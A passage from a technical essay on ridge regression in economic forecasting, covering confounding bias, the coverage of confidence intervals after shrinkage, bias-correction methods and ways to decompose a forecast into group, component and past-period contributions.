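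A ridge coefficient can differ from both a predictor's slope when used alone and its effect when the other predictors are held fixed. For example, central banks raise interest rates when they expect inflation, so the policy rate and expected inflation are correlated. Suppose their correlation is 0.95 over 50 quarters, and their standardised effects on future inflation are 0.8 for expected inflation and −0.3 for the policy rate. A forecaster who sees only a high policy rate should predict higher inflation, with a slope of $-0.3+0.95\times0.8=0.46$. But if two quarters have the same expected inflation and their policy rates differ by one standard deviation, the quarter with the higher rate should have future inflation 0.3 standard deviations lower. Ridge with a penalty of 5 gives the policy rate an average coefficient of 0.05, which is close to neither 0.46 nor −0.3.

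The effect of a decision to raise rates is −0.3 only if two further assumptions hold. First, expected inflation must capture every reason the bank changes its rate that also affects future inflation. Second, expected inflation must not respond to the rate itself, because the coefficient leaves out any effect a rate increase has through lowering expectations. No amount of data on these two series can confirm either assumption.

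A natural remedy is to penalise the control variables but not the coefficient of interest. DiTraglia and Liu (2025), in *Bayesian Double Machine Learning for Causal Inference*, derive the bias that remains. For a standardised policy variable and one standardised control with effect $\beta_c$ and correlation $r$, their formula reduces to

$$\text{bias}=r\,\beta_c\,\frac{\lambda}{T(1-r^2)+\lambda}.$$

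Ridge shrinks the control's coefficient, so the regression removes only part of the control's influence, and the rest is attributed to the policy through its unpenalised coefficient. The bias is large when the control affects both the target and the policy, which is when the researcher needs it in the equation. *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation* (2016) named this "regularization-induced confounding". In the interest-rate example, the bias is 0.38, and the average estimate rises to 0.08, further from the true −0.3 than when ridge penalised both coefficients.

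DiTraglia and Liu describe a common remedy called double machine learning. The researcher uses the controls to predict the target and, separately, the policy variable, then regresses the errors of the first prediction on the errors of the second. Shrinkage leaves some of the controls' influence in both sets of errors, so the two mistakes are multiplied together instead of entering at full size. The next table compares the methods with an error variance of 1 and a penalty of 5 for those that use one.

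| Method | Average estimate of the rate's effect (truth −0.30) | Standard deviation across samples |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.30 | 0.45 |
| Ridge, both coefficients penalised | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Ridge, only expected inflation penalised | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Double method with ridge | −0.24 | 0.42 |

The double method recovers most of the effect, but its estimates are almost as noisy as those from least squares. With one control, it can't do better, because the rate hardly moved independently of expected inflation. It is more useful with many controls. DiTraglia and Liu show that with $p$ controls and $n$ observations, the bias from simply shrinking the controls is of order $p/n$, while the bias from the double method and from their own Bayesian version is of order $p^2/n^2$. For 100 controls and 1,000 observations, these are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

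### Stable coefficients can all be wrong

People often defend ridge coefficients by showing that they barely change when the sample does. The penalty guarantees this whatever the data. Along a component with eigenvalue $d$, the variance of the ridge estimate is $\sigma^2 d/(d+\lambda)^2$, which is largest when $d=\lambda$. It follows that for every coefficient

$$\text{Var}(b_k)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{4\lambda}.$$

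*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent bound and finds that the least stable coefficients in several real datasets come close to it over a wide range of penalties. With an error variance of 1 and a penalty of 5, no coefficient can have a standard deviation above 0.22, however collinear the predictors are and whether or not any of them affects the target. A stable coefficient is therefore evidence that the penalty is limiting variance.

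The bias persists from sample to sample. When only the first survey matters, the second has a positive ridge coefficient in 83% of samples of 50 quarters, so two researchers with separate data would usually agree that it has a positive effect. More data can strengthen their agreement. If λ stays at 5, the bias fades as the sample grows, but many programs define the penalty relative to the average squared error instead of the sum, which makes λ grow with the number of observations. With 5,000 observations and λ at 500, true effects of (0.8, −0.3) still give average estimates of (0.42, 0.05), now with a standard deviation of only 0.016, so nearly every sample would show the wrong sign on the second survey.

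A sample in which the predictors moved differently provides a more informative check. If the surveys had been uncorrelated, a penalty of 5 would have given coefficients of 0.73 and −0.27. The true effects here are the same in both periods, so a large change in the ridge coefficients between them may mean only that the correlation changed.

Plausible signs are not much better as evidence. As with the Longley data, a large enough penalty gives ridge coefficients the signs of the simple correlations. Sharma and colleagues find the same tendency in data that describe superconducting materials with 81 overlapping measures of chemical composition. The signs of simple correlations usually look right to economists, who see the same patterns in charts. Surveys, orders and hours all rise with growth, so enough shrinkage makes all their coefficients positive, even if one has a negative effect once the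 others are known. Analysts who increase the penalty until the signs look reasonable, as users of the ridge trace often do, cannot treat those signs as evidence for the model.

Sharma and colleagues go further and treat opposite signs on similar measures as a failure of interpretation. In their data, least squares gives the mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass opposite signs even with 200 observations per predictor. At that sample size the estimates are fairly precise, and the equation explains about 74% of the variance both in and out of sample. Their standard is too strict for economics. A short-term and a long-term interest rate are similar measures, but if the gap between them drives the target, their effects have opposite signs. Ridge makes opposite signs less likely whether or not they are correct, so their disappearance does not show that they were a mistake.

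Their more important finding is that the pattern of coefficients can change drastically with the penalty while predictive accuracy stays essentially the same. Forecast accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer the coefficients at the chosen λ to those at a neighbouring one. Sharma and colleagues suggest selecting fewer variables, but when predictors are correlated the selection can be just as arbitrary, as the changes in the lasso's selected variables show.

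### Information from outside the data

The data in the two-survey example provide little information about how to divide the total effect, so ridge's even division comes from the penalty. Smith and Campbell (1980) objected that ridge adds prior information without stating it. Readers can more easily dispute the belief that the coefficients are probably small and similar when an analyst states it openly than when the analyst reports only a penalty of 5, which seems to be a technical setting.

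With an error variance of 1, setting the penalty to 5 amounts to assuming, before seeing the data, that effects of (0.25, 0.25) are 1.4 times as plausible as (0.5, 0) and 4.5 times as plausible as (0.8, −0.3). An economist might well accept this assumption for two business surveys, but it is hard to defend for expected inflation and the policy rate, because theory predicts effects of opposite sign.

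The assumption also depends on how the analyst writes the equation. Jensen and Ramirez attribute this concern to the two critics and to Smith and Campbell's discussants. If the forecaster replaces the surveys with their standardised sum and standardised gap, the same penalty of 5 turns true effects of (0.8, −0.3) into average estimates of (0.73, −0.27). The second survey's average coefficient is then negative instead of positive.

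Marquardt's published reply was titled "You should standardize the predictor variables in your regression models". As Sardy summarises it, Marquardt argued that standardised predictors have no units, so analysts can compare their coefficients and use relative size to decide which variables to drop. A prior that treats all coefficients alike also makes sense only if they are in the same units. Standardising keeps the result the same whether a series is measured in dollars or billions of dollars. But the result can still change if the forecaster replaces the original series with their sums and gaps, even when those are standardised too.

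Hoerl and Kennard anticipated part of the criticism. Because ridge assumes some bound on the coefficients, they concluded that no clear-cut, automatic procedure could choose the penalty. They thought that anyone with real data knows something about which coefficients are possible but finds it hard to express mathematically. That is a fair defence of ridge when the user is a chemical engineer who knows the process, but a weaker one when a program chooses λ by cross-validation and nobody checks whether equal, independent priors suit the variables.

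Ridge's gains depend on the prior being roughly right. Newhouse and Oman (1971), in *An Evaluation of Ridge Estimators*, found that every version of ridge they simulated did worse than least squares for at least some true coefficients, and that this happened often. Casella (1980), in *Minimax Ridge Regression Estimation*, derived the exact conditions under which a large class of ridge estimators is guaranteed to do no worse than least squares whatever the true coefficients are, and showed that imposing these conditions would probably sacrifice the stability that Hoerl and Kennard wanted.

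DiTraglia and Liu consider a convenient prior usually harmless for prediction, as long as its variance is reasonable, but not for causal effects. They cite a result by Linero about the bias from ignoring the controls. This bias is a sum with one term per control. Each term is the control's link to the policy multiplied by its effect on the target. If the analyst gives the links and the effects separate priors centred on zero, the terms are as likely to be negative as positive. With hundreds of controls they nearly cancel, so the analyst has unintentionally assumed that there is almost no confounding to adjust for.

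### Policy simulations for Bangladesh

In *Ridge Regression as a Policy Forecasting Tool in Low-Data Environments*, Bari (2025) uses ridge to regress growth in Bangladesh's GDP per person from 1990 to 2025 on population growth, the savings rate and inflation. The equation has an $R^2$ of 0.686. Bari describes the coefficients as "stable, interpretable" despite collinearity and uses them to simulate policies such as raising the savings rate or slowing population growth. These policies appear to offer considerable gains.

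Ridge is a reasonable choice for forecasting from at most 36 annual observations. The simulations ask more of it, because they change one predictor and leave the others where they are. Suppose, for illustration, that saving and slower population growth had a correlation of 0.9 over the period, that a one-standard-deviation rise in saving adds 0.6 points to growth, and that population growth has no effect. With a penalty of 3.6, a tenth of the number of observations, ridge would on average produce these simulations:

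| Simulated change (one standard deviation) | True effect on growth | Ridge simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher saving | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Slower population growth | 0 | 0.14 |
| Both together | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The simulation of both changes is nearly right, but a government that acted on the second row would pay for a policy that does nothing. The estimates would still look stable and have sensible signs, and the fit would not reveal the problem, because dividing the effect differently among the predictors hardly changes $R^2$. The actual coefficients might be much more accurate than this if the penalty was light or the three predictors were only weakly correlated, so readers need to know both the penalty and the correlations to judge the simulations.

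Even perfect estimates of each predictor's effect with the others held fixed would not settle the policy question, because faster growth can also raise saving. Households with rising incomes can save more easily. Neither ridge nor least squares corrects for this reverse causation. Bari's equation is more reliable for forecasting growth than for answering the policy question, if saving, population growth and inflation continue to move together as they have since 1990.

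### What least squares offers instead

In most of these examples, least squares would not have produced a better point estimate of each effect. But when the equation is right, its coefficients are centred on the true effects, and their wide scatter correctly shows that the data cannot separate those effects. For the policy rate, a least-squares estimate of −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.45 makes it clear that the effect is very uncertain. The ridge estimate of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.16 looks like a fairly precise finding of almost no effect.

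Least squares can also estimate some quantities involving correlated predictors very well. Tsao (2018), in *Average group effect of strongly correlated predictor variables is estimable*, proves that the average coefficient of a strongly correlated group becomes easier to estimate as the correlation rises. The example is a standard dataset on the heat given off by 13 batches of cement as they harden, in which the four ingredients form two correlated pairs. Tsao first reverses the sign of one ingredient in each pair to make both correlations positive.

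| | Least-squares estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| First pair, separate coefficients | 31.6 and −2.3 | 14.3 and 15.8 |
| First pair, average | 14.7 | 1.5 |
| Second pair, separate coefficients | 27.5 and 8.4 | 36.8 and 38.8 |
| Second pair, average | 17.9 | 1.6 |

No individual coefficient is statistically significant at the 5% level, but both averages are at least ten times their standard errors. Ridge would add little here, since in the survey regression it lowers the standard deviation of the summed coefficients only from 0.143 to 0.136 and introduces a small bias. But Tsao's result requires the group to be at most weakly correlated with the other predictors, and in macroeconomic data the business cycle makes most groups correlated. Surveys and hiring would probably have to be treated as one group, but many readers have a narrower question in mind.

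### When a ridge coefficient is still readable

A ridge coefficient can be read much like a least-squares one if its row of $Z$ has an entry close to one for its own predictor and entries close to zero for the others. The forecaster can check this before looking at the target, because $Z$ depends only on the predictors and the penalty. With two predictors and 50 observations, the entries are:

| Correlation | Own effect, λ = 0.5 | Other's effect, λ = 0.5 | Own effect, λ = 5 | Other's effect, λ = 5 |
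|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

An uncorrelated predictor's coefficient can still be interpreted under the heavier penalty, since it is 9% too small but includes none of the other series' effect. At a correlation of 0.8, a penalty of 0.5 does almost no harm. At 0.95, the same penalty is tolerable if the two effects are of similar size, but not if the other effect is ten times as large, because the coefficient then combines 91% of its own predictor's effect with 8% of the other's, and the two amounts are nearly equal.

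In a panel of 130 series, a row has 129 entries for other predictors, and many small entries can add up. Some coefficients may pass the test while others in the same equation fail, so a forecaster may still be able to interpret part of the equation. But when predictors are strongly correlated, ridge barely reduces the variance of the coefficients that remain interpretable. At a correlation of 0.95, a penalty of 0.5 lowers each coefficient's standard deviation only from 0.45 to 0.38. A penalty of 5 lowers it to 0.16 but mixes nearly a third of the other survey's effect into each coefficient.

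## Standard errors and intervals after shrinkage

A program that prints ridge coefficients can also print their standard errors. If the regression errors have constant variance and no correlation over time, the variance of the estimates is

$$\text{Var}(b_\lambda)=\sigma^2(X'X+\lambda I)^{-1}X'X\,(X'X+\lambda I)^{-1},$$

and the standard errors are the square roots of its diagonal entries. In the two-survey regression with a penalty of 5, both are 0.16, compared with 0.45 under least squares. The formula is correct, but it leaves out the bias, and readers use a standard error to judge how far an estimate may be from the truth.

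### How often the usual interval misses

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. If the bias is $r$ standard errors, the interval contains the true coefficient with probability $\Phi(1.96-r)-\Phi(-1.96-r)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Bias in standard errors | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the 95% interval | 95% | 92% | 83% | 48% | 15% |

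When the true coefficients are 0.5 on the first survey and 0 on the second, the ridge coefficient on the second survey averages 0.15, with a standard error of 0.16. The usual 5% test then falsely finds an effect of the second survey in about 16% of samples, and nearly all of these false effects are positive. When the true coefficients are 0.8 and −0.3, as in the example of expected inflation and the policy rate, the interval for the second coefficient contains −0.3 in only 42% of samples.

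If the penalty grows with the sample size, more data make the interval less likely to contain the true value. In the earlier case with 5,000 observations, the bias is about 22 standard errors, so the interval almost never contains the true value.

A forecaster cannot simply subtract the bias, because it depends on the unknown coefficients. Obenchain (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Ridge Regression*, gives an unbiased estimate of each component's mean squared error, which includes the squared bias. However, this estimate is too noisy to be a good basis for an interval. When the coefficients are (0.5, 0), the true mean squared error for the gap between the surveys is 0.10, while the two unlucky samples from earlier give estimates of 0.63 and 0.04. The estimate of 0.04 is smaller than the variance alone, which is impossible for the true error, and Obenchain's software replaces such values with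 larger ones.

### Obenchain's 1977 result

Obenchain showed in 1977 that ridge's smaller standard errors do not lead to better tests. If the amount of shrinkage is fixed in advance, ridge gives the same F-ratios and t-statistics as least squares, according to the paper's abstract as quoted in *The Raise Regression* (2021).

In the first unlucky sample, least squares estimates a single component, the difference between the two coefficients, as 1.9 with a standard error of 0.89. Ridge divides both the estimate and its standard error by three, giving 0.63 and 0.30, so the t-statistic remains 2.1.

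A single survey's coefficient needs more work, because ridge mixes in part of the other survey's effect. A valid test of whether the second survey matters has to remove that part:

1. If the second survey has no effect, the best estimate of the first survey's effect comes from a regression on the first survey alone. This equals $b_1+0.95\,b_2$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the least-squares estimates from the full regression.
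2. Ridge passes 0.31 of the first survey's effect to the second coefficient. Without any effect of its own, the second ridge coefficient should therefore be about $0.31\,(b_1+0.95\,b_2)$.
3. Subtracting this from the actual ridge coefficient, $0.31\,b_1+0.64\,b_2$, leaves $0.35\,b_2$.

The shrunken estimate is 0.35 times the least-squares estimate, and its standard error shrinks by the same factor. The t-statistic in this sample is therefore −1.5, the same as under least squares.

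Shrinkage doesn't improve confidence intervals either. *The Raise Regression* quotes a 1979 follow-up which concludes that intervals around biased estimators have a greater maximum width than least-squares intervals with the same confidence level. In the first unlucky sample, the least-squares interval for the second coefficient runs from −1.59 to 0.19. An interval centred on the ridge estimate of −0.08 could keep the 95% guarantee by covering that whole range, but it would have to run from −1.59 to 1.43, making it 70% longer.

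Anyone who knows the predictors and the penalty can convert the ridge estimates back to the least-squares estimates, so the penalty adds no information from the data about any single effect. Ballarin cites Pratt's more general 1961 result that no method valid for all possible coefficients can produce meaningfully shorter intervals than other valid methods. A forecaster who wants shorter intervals has to assume something about the coefficients.

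### Correcting the bias

Gao and Tsay (2024), in *Optimal Bias-Correction and Valid Inference in High-Dimensional Ridge Regression*, estimate the bias from the ridge coefficients themselves. On average, ridge falls short of the true coefficients by $\lambda(X'X+\lambda I)^{-1}\beta$. Their method works as follows:

1. Put the ridge estimate in place of $\beta$ in this expression and add the result to the ridge estimate.
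2. Since the ridge estimate was itself too small, some bias remains, equal to $\lambda^2(X'X+\lambda I)^{-2}\beta$. Estimate it in the same way and add it too.
3. Repeat until the coefficients hardly change.

After $k$ rounds, the method keeps the fraction

$$1-\left(\frac{\lambda}{d+\lambda}\right)^{k+1}$$

of the least-squares estimate along a component with eigenvalue $d$. This fraction approaches one, so the corrected estimates approach least squares. The table follows the second survey's coefficient, whose true value is zero, when the first survey's is 0.5. The last column adds up the squared errors of both coefficients.

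| Rounds | Average estimate | Length of 95% interval | Coverage | Total squared coefficient error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ridge) | 0.15 | 0.64 | 84% | 0.110 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 93% | 0.158 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 1.27 | 94% | 0.219 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 95% | 0.344 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.76 | 95% | 0.401 |
| Least squares | 0 | 1.78 | 95% | 0.410 |

Two rounds of correction can give almost full coverage with an interval 29% shorter than that of least squares, but this depends on the true coefficients. If they are (1, −1), coverage is only 85%. Full correction restores the coverage guarantee but also brings back all the variance that ridge had removed.

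Gao and Tsay's simulations show the same return to least squares. With 50 predictors, 100 observations and a penalty of 5, ridge has a total squared coefficient error of 78.8. The error falls to 34.3 after five rounds, then rises to 49.9 after a hundred, almost exactly the 50 expected from least squares. A few rounds help here because the initial penalty was far too strong.

The predictors in that simulation are uncorrelated. Gao and Tsay explicitly exclude highly correlated predictors from their analysis and suggest transforming or grouping them first. Collinearity is awkward for the method because it can require many rounds. By the formula, if ridge keeps only 10% of the estimate along a weak direction, restoring 95% of it takes about 28 rounds.

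With more predictors than observations, some linear combinations of the predictors do not vary in the sample. Gao and Tsay prove that no linear transformation of the target data can remove the resulting bias. They propose keeping only the predictors with the largest corrected coefficients, fewer than the number of observations, and then running ridge and the correction again. This requires that only a limited number of predictors matter and that their coefficients are not too small. In their simulations the method always found all the relevant predictors, but the predictors were independent and only ten were relevant, with coefficients between 2 and 5 in absolute value. Macroeconomic data with many small, overlapping effects are a much harder case.

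### What the method did for US inflation

Gao and Tsay also apply the correction to 123 monthly US series from July 1962 to December 2019. They forecast consumer price inflation from its own last ten values and 60 principal components of the other series. Using components avoids much of the collinearity in the original data.

The 95% intervals for forecasts one and two months ahead each contained the outcome in 127 of the last 138 months (92.0%). Keeping only 31 of the 70 predictors raised the one-month figure to 129 (93.5%). Over 138 months, the coverage of perfect 95% intervals would often differ from 95% by two percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from 95%.

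Some undercoverage is likely, though. Gao and Tsay estimate the error variance by dividing the sum of squared residuals by the number of observations, without allowing for the 70 coefficients. With a complete correction, this omission alone would lower the expected coverage to about 93%. They also chose the penalty that gave the smallest forecast errors in these same 138 months, which makes the test easier to pass.

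The test shows that the corrected intervals are usable, but Gao and Tsay do not report intervals for uncorrected ridge or least squares, so it does not show whether the correction improved them. The test also does not check any coefficient. The corrected interval surrounds the corrected forecast, which approaches the least-squares forecast as the number of rounds grows, so a forecaster who chose ridge for its accuracy would lose that advantage.

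### Ridge in vector autoregressions

Ballarin derives large-sample distributions for ridge estimates of vector autoregressions. These show when ridge can have a smaller variance without a lasting bias.

| How the penalty grows with the sample size $T$ | Bias relative to the standard error | Variance compared with least squares |
|---|---|---|
| More slowly than $\sqrt T$ | Disappears | The same |
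| In proportion to $\sqrt T$ | Remains and depends on the true coefficients | The same |
| In proportion to $T$ for negligible coefficients, more slowly than $\sqrt T$ for the others | Disappears | Smaller |

Only the last case offers a gain, and it requires the researcher to know which coefficients are negligible. Those coefficients must approach zero faster than $1/\sqrt T$, as the coefficients on distant lags might. A researcher who uses the data to pick them has to account for that choice in the intervals. Ballarin's theory also does not cover choosing the penalty by cross-validation.

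Ballarin tests the intervals for impulse responses, which trace how each series reacts over time to a one-off shock. The tests use samples of 200 periods from two simulated economies, one with three series that return to normal fairly quickly after a shock and one with seven very persistent series. The table gives the coverage of nominal 90% intervals, with their average length in brackets.

| Method | Investment growth after 8 periods | Investment growth after 24 periods | Consumption after 8 periods | Consumption after 24 periods |
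|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 87% (5.78) | 94% (3.56) | 75% (1.97) | 70% (2.24) |
| Ridge | 94% (5.82) | 95% (3.09) | 60% (1.74) | 65% (1.88) |
| Ridge, heavy penalty on distant lags | 88% (4.84) | 89% (2.48) | 55% (1.57) | 62% (1.74) |
| Bayesian, shrinking towards zero | 88% (4.70) | 96% (3.11) | 60% (1.65) | 74% (2.24) |
| Bayesian, hierarchical | 89% (4.50) | 96% (3.13) | 70% (1.79) | 84% (2.77) |
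| Local projections | 99% (10.97) | 99% (14.70) | 94% (3.92) | 90% (5.88) |

In the less persistent economy, which includes investment growth, ridge intervals after 24 periods are 13% shorter than least-squares intervals and contain the true value slightly more often. Ballarin explains that shrinking the coefficients on distant lags towards zero reflects a prior assumption that is correct in this case.

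In the persistent economy, which includes consumption, shrinking towards zero makes the estimated responses die out too soon. Least squares intervals already contain the true response too rarely there, and ridge intervals do so even less often at both horizons in the table. Coverage is better with the hierarchical Bayesian model, which can shrink towards values other than zero and estimates how strongly to shrink. Local projections, which run a separate regression for each horizon, are the only method in the table to reach 90% coverage in all four cases, but their intervals are two to four times as long as those of least squares.

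### Bayesian intervals

Under the prior belief that makes the ridge estimate a posterior mean, the posterior variance along a component is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{d+\lambda}=\frac{\sigma^2d}{(d+\lambda)^2}+\frac{\sigma^2\lambda}{(d+\lambda)^2}.$$

The first term on the right is the ridge estimate's sampling variance. The second is its squared bias, averaged over the prior distribution of the coefficients. A Bayesian interval therefore has the same centre as the usual ridge interval but is wider, because it allows for bias of the size expected under the prior. The next table compares coverage for the second survey's coefficient at a penalty of 5.

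| True coefficients | Ridge standard error | Two rounds of correction | Bayesian | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 84% | 94% | 99% | 95% |
| (0.8, −0.3) | 42% | 92% | 85% | 95% |
| (1, −1) | 2% | 85% | 19% | 95% |
| Length of interval | 0.64 | 1.27 | 1.05 | 1.78 |

If the true coefficients came from the prior distribution, the Bayesian interval would contain them in exactly 95% of cases. Coverage is higher for coefficients near the prior mean and much lower for coefficients that are unlikely under the prior. Coefficients of (1, −1) differ by 2, which is more than three prior standard deviations, so they are very unlikely under the prior.

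Obenchain measures the sample's share of the posterior precision by the average shrinkage factor, which is 64% here. The prior supplies the other 36%, so anyone who reports a Bayesian interval for either coefficient should state the prior and show how the interval changes under a different one.

### Forecast intervals can be checked

A forecast interval has to allow for both estimation error and unavoidable error, which is usually much larger. In the survey regression with true coefficients of (0.5, 0), an interval of ±1.96 around the ridge forecast makes no allowance for estimation error, but it still contains 94.7% of outcomes as long as the surveys keep moving together. The bias that makes the interval for a coefficient unreliable therefore has little effect on the interval for growth.

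Forecasters eventually observe the outcomes they predict, so they can set a 95% interval wide enough to have covered 95% of their past out-of-sample forecast errors. This can't be done for coefficients, because their true values are never observed. The past errors already include the unavoidable error, the variance and the bias, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate each separately. The forecaster should then check how often later outcomes fall inside the interval, because its coverage of the errors used to set its width will be too favorable.

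Such checks need many forecasts. When forecasting growth over the next twelve months, neighbouring forecasts cover overlapping periods, and 138 months contain only eleven separate years. The errors must also come from conditions similar to those in the forecast period. If their standard deviation doubles in a crisis, a 95% interval based on calm years covers only 67% of outcomes.

Forecast intervals can also have a good record when a coefficient is badly biased. If growth depends on the gap between the surveys, with true coefficients of (1, −1), the ±1.96 interval still contains 94% of outcomes while the surveys move together. It contains only 73% when one survey is a standard deviation above its mean and the other is a standard deviation below, and a forecaster could not have predicted this drop from past errors.

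## Explaining a ridge forecast without reading coefficients one by one

A committee that receives a growth forecast usually wants to know what lies behind it. As Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2024) argue in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, a single coefficient is "nearly meaningless" for this purpose in a system of 150 correlated variables, and under ridge it also mixes in the effects of other series. The forecast itself, however, is an exact sum. If $x_*$ contains today's standardised predictor values, the forecast differs from the target's average by

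$$x_*'b_\lambda=\sum_{k=1}^{K}x_{*k}\,b_k.$$

The forecaster can add up these terms, or rearrange them, in ways that depend less on how ridge divided the total.

### Contributions of groups

The simplest approach is to add up the terms within each group of related series, such as labour-market, price or financial series. In the two-survey regression with a penalty of 5, for example, both surveys might be one standard deviation above average. The first survey then contributes 0.55 to the forecast and the second −0.08 in the first unlucky sample, while in the second sample they contribute 0.09 and 0.39. The total is about 0.48 both times.

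The total is steadier because ridge nearly preserves the sum of the two effects, even when it splits that sum badly between the surveys. This helps only when the surveys have similar readings. If the first is at +1 and the second at −1, the group's contribution depends on the difference between the coefficients. With true effects of 0.5 and 0, the estimated contribution then averages 0.17, while the true contribution is 0.5.

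Grouping also fails when the groups are correlated with each other. This example adds hours worked and hiring to the regression, with a correlation of 0.95 between them and no effect on growth. The table shows average contributions when all four series are at +1, with standard deviations across samples in brackets.

| | True | Groups uncorrelated, λ = 5 | Groups correlated at 0.9, λ = 5 | Groups correlated at 0.9, λ = 20 |
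|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 0.50 | 0.32 (0.16) | 0.28 (0.19) | 0.17 (0.08) |
| Second survey | 0 | 0.15 (0.16) | 0.11 (0.19) | 0.12 (0.08) |
| Both surveys | 0.50 | 0.48 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.23) | 0.29 (0.12) |
| Both labour series | 0 | 0 (0.14) | 0.09 (0.23) | 0.16 (0.12) |
| All four series | 0.50 | 0.48 (0.19) | 0.49 (0.14) | 0.45 (0.13) |

With a correlation of 0.9 between the groups, ridge treats them much as it treated the two surveys. It assigns part of the surveys' effect to the labour market, and that part grows with the penalty. Only the total for all four series stays close to its true value. A forecaster could merge the two groups into one called "real activity", which would be more accurate but less informative for the committee.

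A group's contribution also depends on how many series it contains. Suppose the labour market and business confidence each have a true effect of 0.5 and their correlation is 0.9, but the dataset has one labour-market series and ten identical confidence surveys. With a penalty of 5, the average contributions are 0.35 for the labour market and 0.63 for confidence. With one series of each kind, both would be 0.475. Group contributions always add up to the model's forecast, but they describe the economy only if the groups are nearly uncorrelated and the equation is right. Recomputing them at half and twice the chosen λ quickly shows where contributions shift from one group to another.

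### Contributions of components

Principal components are uncorrelated in the sample, so they avoid that problem. If $z_{*i}$ is today's value of component $i$ and $a_i$ its least-squares coefficient, the same forecast is

$$x_*'b_\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{d_i}{d_i+\lambda}\,a_i\,z_{*i}.$$

Changing λ rescales each component's contribution by a known factor. It cannot reverse a contribution's sign or shift part of it to another component. The contributions of the leading components hardly depend on λ unless the penalty is very heavy.

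Components are hard to explain to the committee. In the four-series example, suppose the correlation between the two groups is only 0.01. The two main components are then the average of all four series and the gap between the groups, not "surveys" and "labour market" as one might expect. If both surveys are at +1 and the labour-market series are at their averages, the group method attributes the whole 0.48 to the surveys. The component method attributes 0.24 to a general upswing and 0.24 to surveys being stronger than the labour market. Both decompositions are correct, and almost nothing in the data favours one over the other.

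In a factor model, the leading components estimate the common forces only up to such a rearrangement, so labeling them "demand" or "monetary policy" requires further assumptions. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues call the interpretation of factors "viscous" and point out that many of these assumptions are untestable. Component contributions therefore show which patterns of co-movement produced the forecast but provide little information about what caused them.

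### Weights on past periods

A ridge forecast is also a weighted sum of past outcomes. The proof takes three steps.

1. Multiplying out both sides shows that $(X'X+\lambda I)X'=X'(XX'+\lambda I)$.
2. Multiplying by the two inverses gives $(X'X+\lambda I)^{-1}X'=X'(XX'+\lambda I)^{-1}$.
3. The left side times $y$ is the usual ridge estimate, so $x_*'b_\lambda=x_*'X'(XX'+\lambda I)^{-1}y$. Everything in front of $y$ is a row of $T$ numbers, one for each past period.

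Adding back the average of the target, the forecast is

$$\hat y=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac1T+w_t\right)y_{t+h},\qquad w_t=x_*'(X'X+\lambda I)^{-1}x_t=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{z_{*i}\,z_{ti}}{d_i+\lambda}.$$

Each period starts with a weight of $1/T$. It gains weight if its predictors deviated from their averages in the same direction as today's, and loses weight if they deviated in the opposite direction. The adjustments $w_t$ sum to zero because the predictors are standardised, so the full weights sum to one.

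In the survey regression with 50 quarters, the equal weight is 2%. The table gives the full weight on several kinds of past quarter.

| Surveys today | Surveys in the past quarter | Least squares | Ridge, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| (1, 1) | (−2, −2) | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| (1, −1) | First above second by 0.32 | 14.8% | 6.3% |
| (1, −1) | First below second by 0.32 | −10.8% | −2.3% |

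The penalty barely matters unless the surveys disagree. When they do, least squares puts very large weights on quarters in which they differed by an ordinary amount, because the sample contains nothing closer to today's gap, and ridge reduces those weights. With independent errors, the forecast's estimation variance is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared weights, so smaller weights produce the variance reduction described earlier. As λ grows, all the weights approach $1/T$.

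Goulet Coulombe and colleagues describe the weights as proximity scores. The second row shows that this description has a limit for ridge, because a past quarter twice as extreme as today gets more weight than one identical to today. Similarity also depends on the choice of series, and ten versions of one survey count ten times. It does not depend on the target, so ridge forecasts of inflation and GDP growth with the same predictors and the same λ use exactly the same weights.

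The method suits macroeconomic data because the samples are short and their dates are familiar. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use quarterly US data from 1961 to 2019 to forecast the years after the pandemic began. In slides with the same title, Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2026) count 1,732 regressors, including lags and moving averages. There are only 235 training quarters, and a reader can place most of them in a recession, an oil shock or a calm expansion. The method also extends to nonlinear models. Forecasts from random forests, boosted trees and neural networks have weights on past outcomes too, though for neural networks the weights are a close approximation.

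They summarise the weights with measures borrowed from portfolio management. Concentration is the share of all absolute weight that falls on the top 5% of quarters. The short position is the sum of the negative weights. Turnover adds up the absolute changes in the weights from one forecast to the next. For inflation one quarter ahead, they report:

| Model | Concentration, 2020Q3 | Short position, 2020Q3 | Concentration, 2022Q2 | Short position, 2022Q2 | Turnover, 2020–2024 |
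|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.16 | −5.27 | 0.13 | −1.68 | 98 |
| Kernel ridge | 0.22 | −2.42 | 0.15 | −1.97 | 90 |
| Factor regression | 0.16 | −18.78 | 0.16 | −1.14 | 265 |
| Random forest | 0.51 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 10 |

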